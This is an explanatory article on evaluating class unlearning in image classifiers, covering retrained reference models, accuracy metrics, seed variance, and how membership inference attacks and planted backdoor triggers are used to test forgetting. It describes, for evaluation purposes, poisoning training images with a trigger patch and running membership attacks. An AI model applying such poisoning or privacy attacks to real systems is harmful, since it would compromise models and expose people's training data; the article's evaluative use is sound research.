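# Attack success rate as a test of class unlearning: membership attacks, backdoors and their limits

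## What it means for a classifier to forget a class

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. In class unlearning, those data are all the training examples of one category, and the aim is a classifier that behaves as if the category had never been in its training set. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that their personal data be erased. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of face recognition, where each person's face is a separate class. A user who leaves such a service and wants their data erased is asking for the deletion of a class.

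Most experiments use simpler data, such as CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Suppose an engineer has trained a classifier on all 50,000 training images and must now remove "automobile". The 5,000 automobile training images are the forget set, and the other 45,000 are the retain set. The 1,000 automobile test images belong to neither set because no model trains on them, but they show how a model treats cars in general rather than the particular cars it learned from.

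The original model is trained on all the data. The retrained model has the same architecture and training recipe but starts from new random weights and is trained only on the retain set. The unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original. Retraining sets the standard because the automobile images cannot have influenced the result, but it is slow, and unlearning methods exist to avoid it. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier without one class took about 42 minutes, while the paper's own method took about two and a half. For a network that takes weeks to train, the same proportional saving can determine whether anyone honours the request.

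A model retrained without cars still has to label a picture of one, and its choice is far from random. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, without the automobile class and found that it mostly labelled automobiles as trucks. This happens because cars look more like trucks than like frogs, not because the labels are sloppy. According to Krizhevsky, the automobile and truck classes do not overlap, since "truck" covers only big trucks and pickups appear in neither class. "Behaving as if the class had never been there" is therefore a fairly specific pattern, and an unlearned model can depart from it in more than one way.

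### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two retraining runs with different random seeds end in different weights, so a careful definition has to compare distributions of models. Write $A(D)$ for the random outcome of training on the dataset $D$, $S$ for the forget set, and $U$ for the random outcome of the unlearning method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual condition, which borrows its form from differential privacy. For every set $R$ of possible models,

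$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no collection of models can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Full retraining is exact by definition. Other exact methods need less computation, but each constrains how the model is built in the first place. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, describe a family of methods that split the training data into separate shards, train a sub-model on each and combine their outputs, so that a deletion requires retraining only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted data. If every shard contains automobiles, forgetting that class means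 retraining every sub-model, so one variant, ARCANE, splits the data by class. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, fixed the image features by hand before looking at any data and fitted only a final linear layer, using a formula in which the data appear only as sums. Data can then be deleted by subtracting their contribution from those sums, and the result matched retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests tested. This design lowers accuracy to about 49% on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet-18 exceeds 90%.

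Approximate unlearning only requires a model to be close to a retrained one, either in its weights or in its behaviour. Some methods have a proven bound on this distance, but most methods for deep networks do not, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these heuristic. With a heuristic method, the only evidence of forgetting comes from tests run afterwards, which is why attack success rates became so important.

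The heuristic methods that recur in the literature work as follows:

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, so that the class fades for lack of practice.
- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, changing the weights so as to increase the error on those images.
- Random relabelling gives each forget-set image a wrong label picked at random and trains on the result.
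- Boundary shifting, from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, either relabels each forget-set image with the nearest wrong class or moves the images into a temporary extra class and then deletes that class.
- SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, measures how strongly each weight affects the error on the forget set and applies random relabelling only to the most affected weights, by default half of them, while continuing to train on the retain set.
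- Projection finds the directions in a layer's activations along which forget-set images differ most from retained ones, and removes those directions from the layer's weights.

The reasoning behind an unlearning method doesn't reliably predict its effect. *SalUn* argues that choosing the right weights is what matters, but *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that the forgotten class was 93.2% recoverable from inside the network with SalUn's choice of weights and 93.9% recoverable with the same number of randomly chosen weights.

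### Three claims that run together

The claim that a model has forgotten automobiles could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The prediction claim is that the model no longer outputs "automobile". The membership claim is that nobody can tell from the model that particular automobile images were in its training data. The information claim is that the network's hidden layers hold no more information about automobiles than those of a retrained network.

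The prediction claim is the easiest to satisfy. The last layer of a ten-class network has one output unit per class. If the automobile unit is deleted, the model can no longer predict "automobile", so its accuracy on the forget set drops to zero. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, every hidden layer stays unchanged. Anyone who attaches a new output unit and trains it can still use everything those layers encoded about cars.

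The membership claim also does not establish the information claim, as the same paper proves with a simple construction. It adds the original model's hidden features to a retrained model and connects these added features to the output with weights of zero. The combined network gives the same outputs as the retrained model on every input, so any attack that only queries the model must get the same result on both. Yet the combined network still contains everything the original model had extracted about automobiles. Because output tests use only predictions, none of them can establish the information claim. Establishing it requires an internal test, which reads the hidden layers or retrains part of the network.

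The information claim does not imply the membership claim either. Exact unlearning guarantees the first, but anyone who kept a copy of the old model may still be able to find out what was deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with exact deletion and a strong membership attack on small, deliberately overfitted linear models. An attacker with only the new model did no better than chance. An attacker with both models could pick out the deleted records almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A membership claim must therefore specify what the attacker has. With class deletion, some leakage is unavoidable, because anyone who compares a ten-label model with its nine-label successor can see which class was removed, though not necessarily which images.

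The information claim also needs to be judged against retraining, because removing all information about automobiles is the wrong target. A network retrained without automobiles still learns from trucks to respond to wheels and windscreens, and those responses also help to separate automobiles from cats. A simple classifier attached to the retrained network's hidden layers can therefore often pick out the deleted class. Erasing more than retraining would is called over-unlearning, and it leaves its own detectable mark.

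### Two attacks and two success rates

A membership inference attack predicts, from a model's behaviour on an example, whether that example was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit their training data more closely than new data, and are often more confident on images they were trained on. To test unlearning, an evaluator runs the attack on the forget set. If the attack classifies those images as training data more often than it would on a model retrained without them, some trace of them remains.

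A backdoor is something an attacker or evaluator deliberately puts into the model. Suppose they stamp a small patch in the corner of some training images and label all of them "bird". The trained network classifies clean photographs normally but tends to classify any photograph with the patch as "bird", whatever it shows. Shafi K. P. and colleagues write this as $F(x)=y$ on clean inputs and $F(x+\Delta)=y_t$ when the trigger $\Delta$ is present, where $y$ is the true label and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. To test unlearning, the evaluator hides the altered images among the data the model will later have to forget. If the deletion works, the patch should no longer cause the model to predict "bird".

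Papers report an "attack success rate" (ASR) for both membership attacks and backdoors, but the two rates measure different things. Membership ASR is the share of forget-set examples, all of them from the original training set, that the attack labels as training members. Backdoor ASR is the share of test images with the trigger added, none of them from the original training set, that the model assigns to the target label.

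The two rates also differ in what counts as a good result. If the forget set contained every altered image, a retrained model never learned to link the patch to the label, so backdoor ASR should fall to about the rate at which such a model picks the target label by ordinary error. Chen and colleagues, who use "ASR" in the membership sense, take the retrained model's value as the target, so lower is not always better. They read a rate near 100% as a sign that the model has forgotten little, and a rate near zero, far below the retrained model's, as a Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Fisher forgetting, an older method that adds noise to the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored zero in their tests, which they counted as a failure.

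Many papers invert the membership result. Fan and colleagues, for example, report the share of forget-set examples that the attack labels as *non*-members, often called MIA efficacy. Their retrained model scores 100 on this scale after the deletion of a class, which is equivalent to a membership ASR of zero. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because the retrained model's value depends on the attack, the network and the data. For the same reason, a figure from one paper is not a suitable target in another.

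### Deleting a class and deleting a random sample

Many of the methods for testing unlearning were developed for forget sets sampled at random from all the classes, rather than for forgetting a whole class. The correct result is very different in the two cases, as the retrained CIFAR-10 models of Fan and colleagues show.

| What the retrained model never trained on | Share of deleted images it misclassifies | Share of deleted images the attack labels as members |
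|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of the training data | 5.24% | about 87% |
| One whole class | 100% | 0% |

In the random-sample row, the retrained model correctly classifies nearly 95% of the deleted images, though it never trained on them. It generalises to them as it does to other unseen images, and its error on the test set was much the same, 5.74%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the retrained model likewise misclassified 36.4% of the deleted images and 36.3% of the test images. The attack wrongly labels 87% of the deleted images in the random-sample row as members because the model's outputs on them closely resemble its outputs on its training data. An unlearned model that misclassified all the deleted images would have failed the test badly.

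A model retrained without a class cannot learn to predict that class by generalising from the others. If the deleted class is "automobile", the model still trains on many examples of other vehicles but none labelled "automobile", so it misclassifies every car.

The memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, makes the difference more precise. It is the probability that a model labels a training example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. For a typical automobile the score should be close to zero, because the model can learn what it needs from the other 4,999. If all 5,000 are removed together, the probability of labelling any of them correctly falls to zero. The effect of deleting a class is therefore very different from the sum of the effects of deleting its members one at a time.

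Unlearning methods also perform differently on a class than on a random sample. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, after plain random relabelling, the model misclassified 7.6% of the deleted images in the random sample, above the target of 5.2%, but only 89.3% of those in the class, below the target of 100%. Projection suits a class because a class occupies distinctive directions in a network's activations, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the directions it finds for a random sample are noise.

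A third request falls between these two, where the forget set holds only part of a class, say 500 of the 5,000 automobile images. Triantafillou and colleagues use it to separate two goals that are both called unlearning. "Untraining" removes the influence of those 500 images, and the model should still recognise cars afterwards. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept that the images represent. A membership attack on the 500 images tests only for untraining, since it can fail to identify them as training data even when the model still recognises cars.

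When the forget set contains every training example of the concept, the two goals coincide, so a whole class in CIFAR-10 is an unusually clean case. For the automobile class, this depends on no cars appearing elsewhere in training. Many practical classifiers start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of photographs, which very probably includes cars. Repeating only the last stage of training without the automobile class then gives a reference model that has lost the label but kept much of what the network had already learned about cars.

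## Setting the reference with retrained models and accuracy

An evaluation of unlearning starts with retrained models, because a score means little until the evaluator knows what a model that never saw the class would get. The evaluator needs several retrained models, because two networks retrained without automobiles from different random seeds will disagree about some trucks and get slightly different scores from a membership attack. The evaluator computes every score on each model and uses the spread as the target. Suppose ten retrained models classify between 84.9% and 86.1% of the retained-class test images correctly. An unlearned model at 85.2% falls inside that reference band, while one at 82% has lost accuracy that retraining would have kept.

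Building such a band on CIFAR-10 takes little time. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) retrained a ResNet-18 in under five minutes on a data-centre graphics card, so retraining ten would take less than an hour.

Their experiment also shows why the retrained models have to follow the original recipe exactly. They deleted a random eighth of the training images, but they also trained the new model for 35 passes through the data instead of the original 50. Test accuracy fell from 89.87% to 85.91%, and accuracy on cats fell from 78.3% to 67.4%. Some of that loss comes from the missing images and some from the shorter training, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. They then ranked variants of an unlearning method by their distance from this one retrained model. The closest variant differed from it in test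 accuracy by 0.64 points and another by 1.16, and using a second retrained model as the reference could have reversed their order.

### Seeds on the unlearned side

The unlearned models need repetition too, and here common practice repeats the wrong step. Many papers train one original model, run the unlearning method on it several times and average the results. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, instead trained 75 original models and unlearned each of them ten times. They deleted whole classes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from CIFAR-20, which has the same images grouped into 20 broader classes. If an evaluator trains $I$ originals and unlearns each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

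$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance from the choice of original model, and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance from randomness in the unlearning run. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For UNSIR, a method that uses learned noise to damage performance on the class and then repairs performance on the others, the two variances in forget-class test accuracy averaged 38.6 and 22.9, in squared percentage points. The average of ten runs from one original therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and with a thousand runs it would still be 6.2. Using ten originals with one run each reduces it to 2.5.

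Repeated runs of a deterministic method from one original model can't show how much its results vary across originals. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. In principle it gives the same result every time from the same original, so earlier papers ran it once. Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in its published code and found that forget accuracy then varied across originals with a standard deviation of about 21 points. They did not retune the method after the correction, so better settings might reduce that figure. The results of random relabelling hardly varied when they deleted a whole class.

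The retrained models usually varied less than the unlearned ones, so a modest number of them can establish the band and most of the budget can go to the unlearned side. If training an original costs $c_{\text{train}}$ and one unlearning run with its evaluation costs $c_{\text{unlearn}}$, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from about

$$J=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

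runs per original. If the two variances are equal and training costs ten times as much, that is three or four runs, and whatever money remains should buy more originals.

### When retraining costs too much

For a network that takes weeks to train, ten retrained models are out of the question. Each cheaper substitute gives up something different.

The least drastic way to save compute is to retrain only once. One retrained model is enough to detect large failures, but not to tell whether a one-point difference from the reference is a fault or ordinary variation between seeds.

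Another option is to test the unlearning method on a smaller network or dataset, where retraining is practical, and assume the result carries over. The benchmarks discussed below give little support for that assumption.

A third option, exact unlearning by sharding, guarantees deletion without full retraining but produces a different kind of model. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) found in *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, that splitting CIFAR-10 into five shards cut test accuracy from 93.24% to 83.82% before any deletion. Deleting 1,000 images from one class then took 96.5% as long as full retraining.

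When a network is trained in stages, repeating only the stages that used the class leaves the earlier learning in place, and the order of the stages matters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They proved that if two linear models learn the same datasets in a different order, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so the two cannot both end up near one retrained model. Their language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters also diverged within a single pass over the forget set. The proof does not cover methods that also train on retained data, and a classifier trained in one run on shuffled images has no stages to reorder. But for a staged network, the evaluator should at least keep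 the order fixed and report it.

Evaluators can partly test class deletion without a retrained model by comparing how the unlearned model behaves on training and test images of the deleted class. If that class is cars, a model retrained without it has trained on neither set, so it should behave similarly on both. If the unlearned model behaves differently on the two sets, it has kept some trace of which car images it trained on. The comparison cannot show whether the unlearned model's behaviour on cars in general is right.

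Ranking methods is less demanding than certifying one model. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analysed a competition with nearly 1,200 teams and found that the order of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of the evaluation. This suggests that versions that need less compute can be enough for ranking. However, a stable order does not show whether even the best method matched the retrained model.

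### The four accuracies

The simplest scores to compare with the band are four accuracies. Retain training accuracy is the share of training images from the retained classes that the model labels correctly, and retain test accuracy is the same share for new images from those classes. Forget training accuracy and forget test accuracy are the corresponding shares for the deleted class.

Chen and colleagues reported all four for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their boundary shifting method has two forms, Boundary Shrink, which uses relabelling, and Boundary Expanding, which uses a temporary extra class. Amnesiac unlearning stores the weight updates made during training and later subtracts those from batches containing deleted data.

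| Model | Retain, training (%) | Retain, test (%) | Forget, training (%) | Forget, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97 | 84.83 | 99.92 | 81.20 |
| Retrained | 100.00 | 85.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 86.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 97.16 | 80.42 | 7.84 | 6.50 |
| Random labels | 98.49 | 81.81 | 10.40 | 7.50 |
| Boundary Shrink | 99.24 | 83.13 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
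| Boundary Expanding | 98.03 | 81.07 | 8.96 | 7.00 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 95.79 | 81.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fisher forgetting | 61.62 | 54.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 |

Retain training accuracy mostly detects severe damage, such as Fisher forgetting's drop to 61.62%, because networks fit their training images so closely that smaller damage barely lowers it. Retain test accuracy is more sensitive and closer to what users of the model would notice. Its target is the retrained model's 85.74%, which here is slightly higher than the original model's accuracy, perhaps because nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten.

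An average over the retained classes can hide uneven damage. The best variant tested by Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues was 0.64 points less accurate than the retrained model overall, but 3.0 points less accurate on deer and 2.2 points more accurate on dogs. Some of that variation is noise, since each class has only 1,000 test images, but a study that deletes automobiles should still report accuracy on trucks, a similar class, separately.

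Forget training accuracy shows whether the model still gives the deleted images their old label, and forget test accuracy shows whether it recognises the class in images it never trained on. Comparing the two requires no retrained model. After random relabelling, the network labelled 10.40% of the deleted training images correctly but only 7.50% of the test images. That gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably left over from training on those particular images. Boundary Shrink appears to have no gap, but its test figure is suspect because 5.94% of 1,000 images is not a whole number. The entry may repeat the training figure.

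Papers use the same names for different quantities, so readers need to check definitions before comparing tables. Lanyon and colleagues measure "forget accuracy" on test images, whereas Li and colleagues measure it on training images and, for most methods, print only the difference from the retrained model. Li and colleagues' "test accuracy" covers all ten classes, including the deleted one. The retrained model's score on it falls from 93.24% to 84.15% after a class deletion because the model cannot classify any of the deleted class's 1,000 test images correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining 9,000 images is 93.5%.

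### Why zero is weak evidence

In ordinary class deletion, every retrained model has zero accuracy on the forget set, so the reference band is just zero. A model that still gives 10% of the deleted images their old label falls outside it. Zero forget accuracy is therefore necessary for unlearning a class, but several kinds of model reach it without having forgotten much.

Chen and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had removed hardly anything, because their membership attack still recognised most of the deleted images afterwards. Yet fine-tuning has the best results in the table. It comes within a point of the retrained model on all four accuracies, while Boundary Shrink, the method they were proposing, misses by about six points on the forget set. Deleting the class's output unit would also reduce accuracy on that class to zero.

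A ruined model can also score zero on the forget set. In the whole-class test by Li and colleagues, the L-CODEC method did so while scoring only 11.13% on the retained training images and 10.00% on the test set. A network that gives every picture the same retained label would score almost exactly the same. Forget accuracy therefore has to be read alongside retain accuracy, but good scores on both still establish only the prediction claim.

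### Where zero is the wrong target

Zero accuracy on the deleted images is the correct target only if the model can't learn to classify them from the retained data. It usually can when only part of a class is deleted. When Li and colleagues removed 1,000 of the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, the retrained model still classified 93.4% of the deleted images correctly. The target also depends on which images are deleted. The retrained model scored 93.1% when the deleted images were the 1,000 easiest for the original model, and 67.3% when they were the 1,000 hardest. The same problem can arise when a whole category is deleted but the model predicts broader labels. For example, if all the images of one CIFAR-100 class are removed from the training data of a network that predicts the 20 broader classes, the network may still learn the correct broad label from the other classes in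 the same group.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied a case where the target accuracy on the forget set is far from zero. They fine-tuned vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 100 formed the forget set. These original models answered at least 95% of the forget questions correctly. Models fine-tuned on only the other 900 still answered 77% to 85% correctly, because the retained data support many of the answers. An unlearned model that got every forget question wrong would therefore be about as far from the target as possible.

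They scored each unlearned model by its total distance from the retrained one on two accuracies,

$$D=\left|\mathrm{FA}-\mathrm{FA}^*\right|+\left|\mathrm{RA}-\mathrm{RA}^*\right|,$$

where FA and RA are forget and retain accuracy and the stars mark the retrained model's values. They also scored the original model, untouched, as a do-nothing baseline. An unlearned model that ends up farther from the retrained one than the original was has made matters worse.

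Six methods at three learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights, produced 234 unlearned models. The authors set aside 64 of them as collapsed because their retain accuracy fell below 70%. Of the remaining 170, 132 had moved closer to the retrained accuracies than the original model had been. But in their average activations near the end of the network on the forget questions, 159 of the 170 had moved farther from the retrained model, and none had moved closer by more than 2.2%.

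So the methods mostly matched the retrained model's accuracies without moving the hidden layers closer to those of the retrained model. The result has two weaknesses. First, activation distance tends to grow with the size of any edit, whatever its direction. Second, each setting had only one retrained model, so it is unclear how far apart two retrained models would be. If they were as far from each other as the unlearned models were from the reference, the finding would be much weaker. The experiment also concerns fine-tuned answers to questions rather than image classes, but it does give a concrete case where matching accuracies did not indicate the state of the hidden layers.

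A second finding carries over more directly. At the lowest learning rate, ranking the six methods by low forget accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by closeness to the retrained model. At the highest rate, the two rankings were exact opposites on one question set and almost exact opposites on the other. Random relabelling had the lowest forget accuracy at every rate, but at the highest rate it was also the farthest from the retrained model. An evaluator who tests only one update strength may therefore get a ranking that reflects that setting and not the methods themselves.

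### Rankings that do not carry over

Changing the forget set can change a ranking of methods as much as changing the learning rate. Li and colleagues used the same network and data throughout and varied only the forget set. The table below shows how many percentage points five of their methods were above or below the retrained model in forget training accuracy. PGU is a gradient method that avoids changes likely to affect retained data. SCRUB trains the model to match the original's outputs on retained images and diverge from them on deleted ones. MSG resets weights that it selects by comparing gradients from the retained and forget sets.

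| Method | Whole class | 20% of one class | 1,000 images from all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGU | +85.1 | −1.6 | +4.6 |
| SSD | 0.0 | −93.4 | −38.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Boundary Shrink | +21.8 | −70.9 | +9.9 |
| MSG | +10.5 | −9.4 | −2.2 |

Of the five methods, PGU is the closest to the retrained model when a fifth of a class is deleted, but the furthest from it when the whole class is deleted. SSD matches the retrained model when a whole class is deleted and keeps its accuracy on the rest, but after deleting a fifth of a class it recognises none of the deleted images. SCRUB's figures in the last two columns mean that it still labelled every deleted image correctly, as the original model had. The results also differ from those in the methods' own papers. Boundary Shrink's forget accuracy was 5.94% in the paper that introduced it and 21.76% here, on a different network. These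 tables give no spread across seeds, so small differences deserve little weight, but differences of 70 or 90 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) dealt with seeds more carefully. It compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, starting from ten original models each time, and the forget set was always a random 10% of the training data. Its main accuracy score divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets, and adds up how far each ratio is from one. This score cannot be used when the forget set is a whole class, because the retrained model's accuracy on that set is zero and the ratio would divide by it. The distance $D$ avoids the problem by using differences instead of ratios.

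MSG and fine-tuning tied for first on this score, each placing in the best group in eight of the nine combinations. MSG's exception was CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, where it came second to last among the 15 methods that produced usable models, with 38% test accuracy against the retrained model's 55%. Fine-tuning was second best there. Cadet and colleagues also found that a method's results varied between seeds and between architectures, even with the same data split and settings.

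The two benchmarks disagree sharply about some methods. CT, which transposes the network's convolutional filters and then trains on the retain set, ranked near the top in *Deep Unlearn*. But in *MUBox*, a CIFAR-10 network had only 66% test accuracy after CT was used to delete 1,000 random images, against 93% for the retrained model. The most likely reason is tuning. Li and colleagues used the settings published with each method, while Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings per method on each combination and kept the best, judged partly by how close their accuracies were to the retrained model's. The methods' high scores on those accuracies are therefore partly a result of this selection. The search also required a retrained model for comparison, so an engineer without one cannot tune this way and may get results closer to those in *MUBox*.

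## Running a membership attack on the forgotten class

Accuracy depends only on the label a model ranks first. A membership inference attack also uses the probabilities the model gives to the labels, so it can detect traces of training that accuracy doesn't show. Chen and colleagues based theirs on the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017). That attack was designed for an outsider who could query a model but did not know its training data. The outsider trained imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data they controlled, and used them to learn how outputs on training examples differ from outputs on new ones. Someone evaluating unlearning already knows which images the model trained on, so the usual test doesn't use shadow models.

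### The procedure

Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, describe the version that many later papers copy. For the deletion of automobiles from CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Take the 9,000 test images of the retained classes as non-members, and draw 9,000 of the 45,000 retained training images as members.
2. Run the unlearned model on all 18,000 images and record its outputs.
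3. Train a two-way classifier, which is the attack, to separate members from non-members using those outputs.
4. Run the unlearned model on the 5,000 automobile training images and apply the attack to the outputs.
5. Divide the number of images labelled as members by 5,000. This is the membership ASR.
6. Repeat all of this on the original model and on each retrained model, and check whether the unlearned model's rate falls inside the retrained models' band.

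The classifier in step 3 can be simple. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a support vector classifier, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. If the evaluator reduces each output to a single number, such as the model's confidence, that boundary is usually a cut-off value.

The non-member group in step 1 must exclude the test images of automobiles. An unlearned model gives those images little probability of being automobiles, so an attack trained on them would learn to classify unrecognised cars as non-members. The rate on the forget set would then drop even if the model still treated its old training images differently from new ones.

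The attack also needs to be fitted separately to each model, because unlearning can make a network less confident on all classes, including those it keeps. A confidence cut-off fitted to the original model would then label many more images as non-members, and the general loss of confidence would look like forgetting.

Holding back some of the 18,000 images is useful for checking how often the attack is wrong. An attack that labels most unseen images as members will produce a high attack success rate on almost any forget set. The attack used by Fan and colleagues labeled most unseen images as members after a random deletion.

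### What the attack reads

A membership attack can use different outputs of the model, and for a deleted class, the choice of output can reverse the result. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025), a study of unlearning in networks with most of their weights removed, recorded five versions of the attack. The table shows how each would treat a typical case in class deletion, where a retrained model gives a photograph of a car a 98% probability of being a truck and a 1% probability of being an automobile.

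| What the attack reads | How it labels the car |
|---|---|
| Correctness: whether the top label is right | Non-member |
| Confidence: the probability of the true label | Non-member |
| Entropy: how evenly the probability is spread over the labels | Member |
| Modified entropy: a version of entropy that penalises confident mistakes | Non-member |
| The full list of probabilities | Depends on the patterns the attack has learned |

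Many attacks use the loss, which for a classifier is normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true label. Loss falls as confidence rises, so ranking images by either one is equivalent here.

The disagreement between the two kinds of entropy follows from their formulas. If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$ and $y$ is the true label, they are

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad H_{\text{mod}}=-(1-p_y)\log p_y-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\log(1-p_i).$$

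Suppose the other eight labels share the remaining 1% equally. Ordinary entropy is then 0.13, on a scale that runs up to 2.30 for ten labels, which indicates a very confident output, typical of a training image. Modified entropy is about 8.4, whereas a confident correct answer would score close to zero. An attack that uses ordinary entropy can therefore classify car images as part of a retrained model's training data when the model has only learned to label them as trucks with high confidence.

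*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* reports that the correctness attack did little better than guessing. Its score stayed constant over a range of ratios of training to test images, then jumped to 1 or fell to 0 once the ratio passed a threshold not far from 1.

The likely reason is that this attack's only input is whether the model classified an image correctly, so it must give all images with the same input the same answer. For example, Chen and colleagues' original model correctly classified 99.97% of retained training images and 84.83% of retained test images. With 9,000 training images (members) and 9,000 test images (non-members), the model classifies about 8,997 members and 7,635 non-members correctly, so the attack does best by labelling every correctly classified image as a member. With 7,600 members and the same 9,000 non-members, the model classifies about 7,598 members and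 7,635 non-members correctly. The attack then does best by labelling every image as a non-member, so the rate on any forget set is zero.

### Near 100%, near zero and the Streisand effect

Chen and colleagues described the attack success rate as a measure that was already widely used. They ran their attack on CIFAR-10 and on a face recogniser for ten celebrities. In both cases, the goal was for the unlearned model to match the retrained model's rate.

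On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left the attack success rate high, gradient ascent pushed it far below the retrained model's, and random relabelling also left it rather low. Amnesiac unlearning and both forms of boundary shifting brought it close to the retrained model's rate, with Boundary Shrink closer than Boundary Expanding.

On the faces, gradient ascent and random relabelling had the opposite problem. Their attack success rates stayed high, although the networks gave only 2.85% and 4.29% of the deleted training images their old label. Chen and colleagues suggest that the basic patterns of a face are harder to erase. The pretrained network they started from may also matter. If it had learned to make confident predictions on faces in general, an attack that ignores the true label would classify the deleted images as members because of that confidence.

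A low rate can be a bad sign, because the behavior that produces it can help an attacker identify the forgotten images. For example, a retrained model might give most unfamiliar cars an 80% probability of being trucks, while an unlearned model spreads its probability almost evenly over all the labels for exactly the 5,000 cars it was made to forget. The standard attack treats uncertainty as evidence that an image is new, so it labels all 5,000 as non-members and the rate is zero. But an attacker who looks for unusually *high* uncertainty can pick them out, which is how the Streisand effect arises.

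Chen and colleagues looked for this by comparing the entropy of the models' outputs. The original model was more certain about its training images, including the forget set, than about test images. Retraining clearly raised the entropy on the forget set. Random relabelling raised it a great deal and gave a distribution unlike the retrained model's, while the boundary methods gave distributions closer to the retrained model's. Boundary Shrink relabels each forget-set image with its *nearest* wrong class partly so that the image ends up near the border of a similar class, where the retrained model also tends to put it.

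They also describe the Streisand effect as the model predicting one class for all the forgotten images. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because the networks that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained classified most automobiles as trucks.

A rate of zero can be the right result. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested class deletion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its retrained models scored exactly zero on both. But because no model can score below zero, a model that is conspicuously uncertain about the forgotten images gets the same rate as one that matches retraining. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to compare the entropies of their predictions, as Chen and colleagues did.

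### The same attack under different scores

Papers turn the attack's answers into a score in several ways. Two papers from 2025 show how confusing this can be. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* both train a support vector classifier on equal numbers of retained training images and test images, then apply it to the forget set. The scores they compute are

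$$\text{membership ASR}=\frac{TP}{|D_f|},\qquad \text{MIA efficacy}=\frac{TN}{|D_f|},$$

where $|D_f|$ is the size of the forget set. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* uses membership ASR, where $TP$ counts the images labelled as members, and treats lower values as better. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* uses MIA efficacy, where $TN$ counts those labelled as non-members, and treats higher values as better. The two scores always add up to one.

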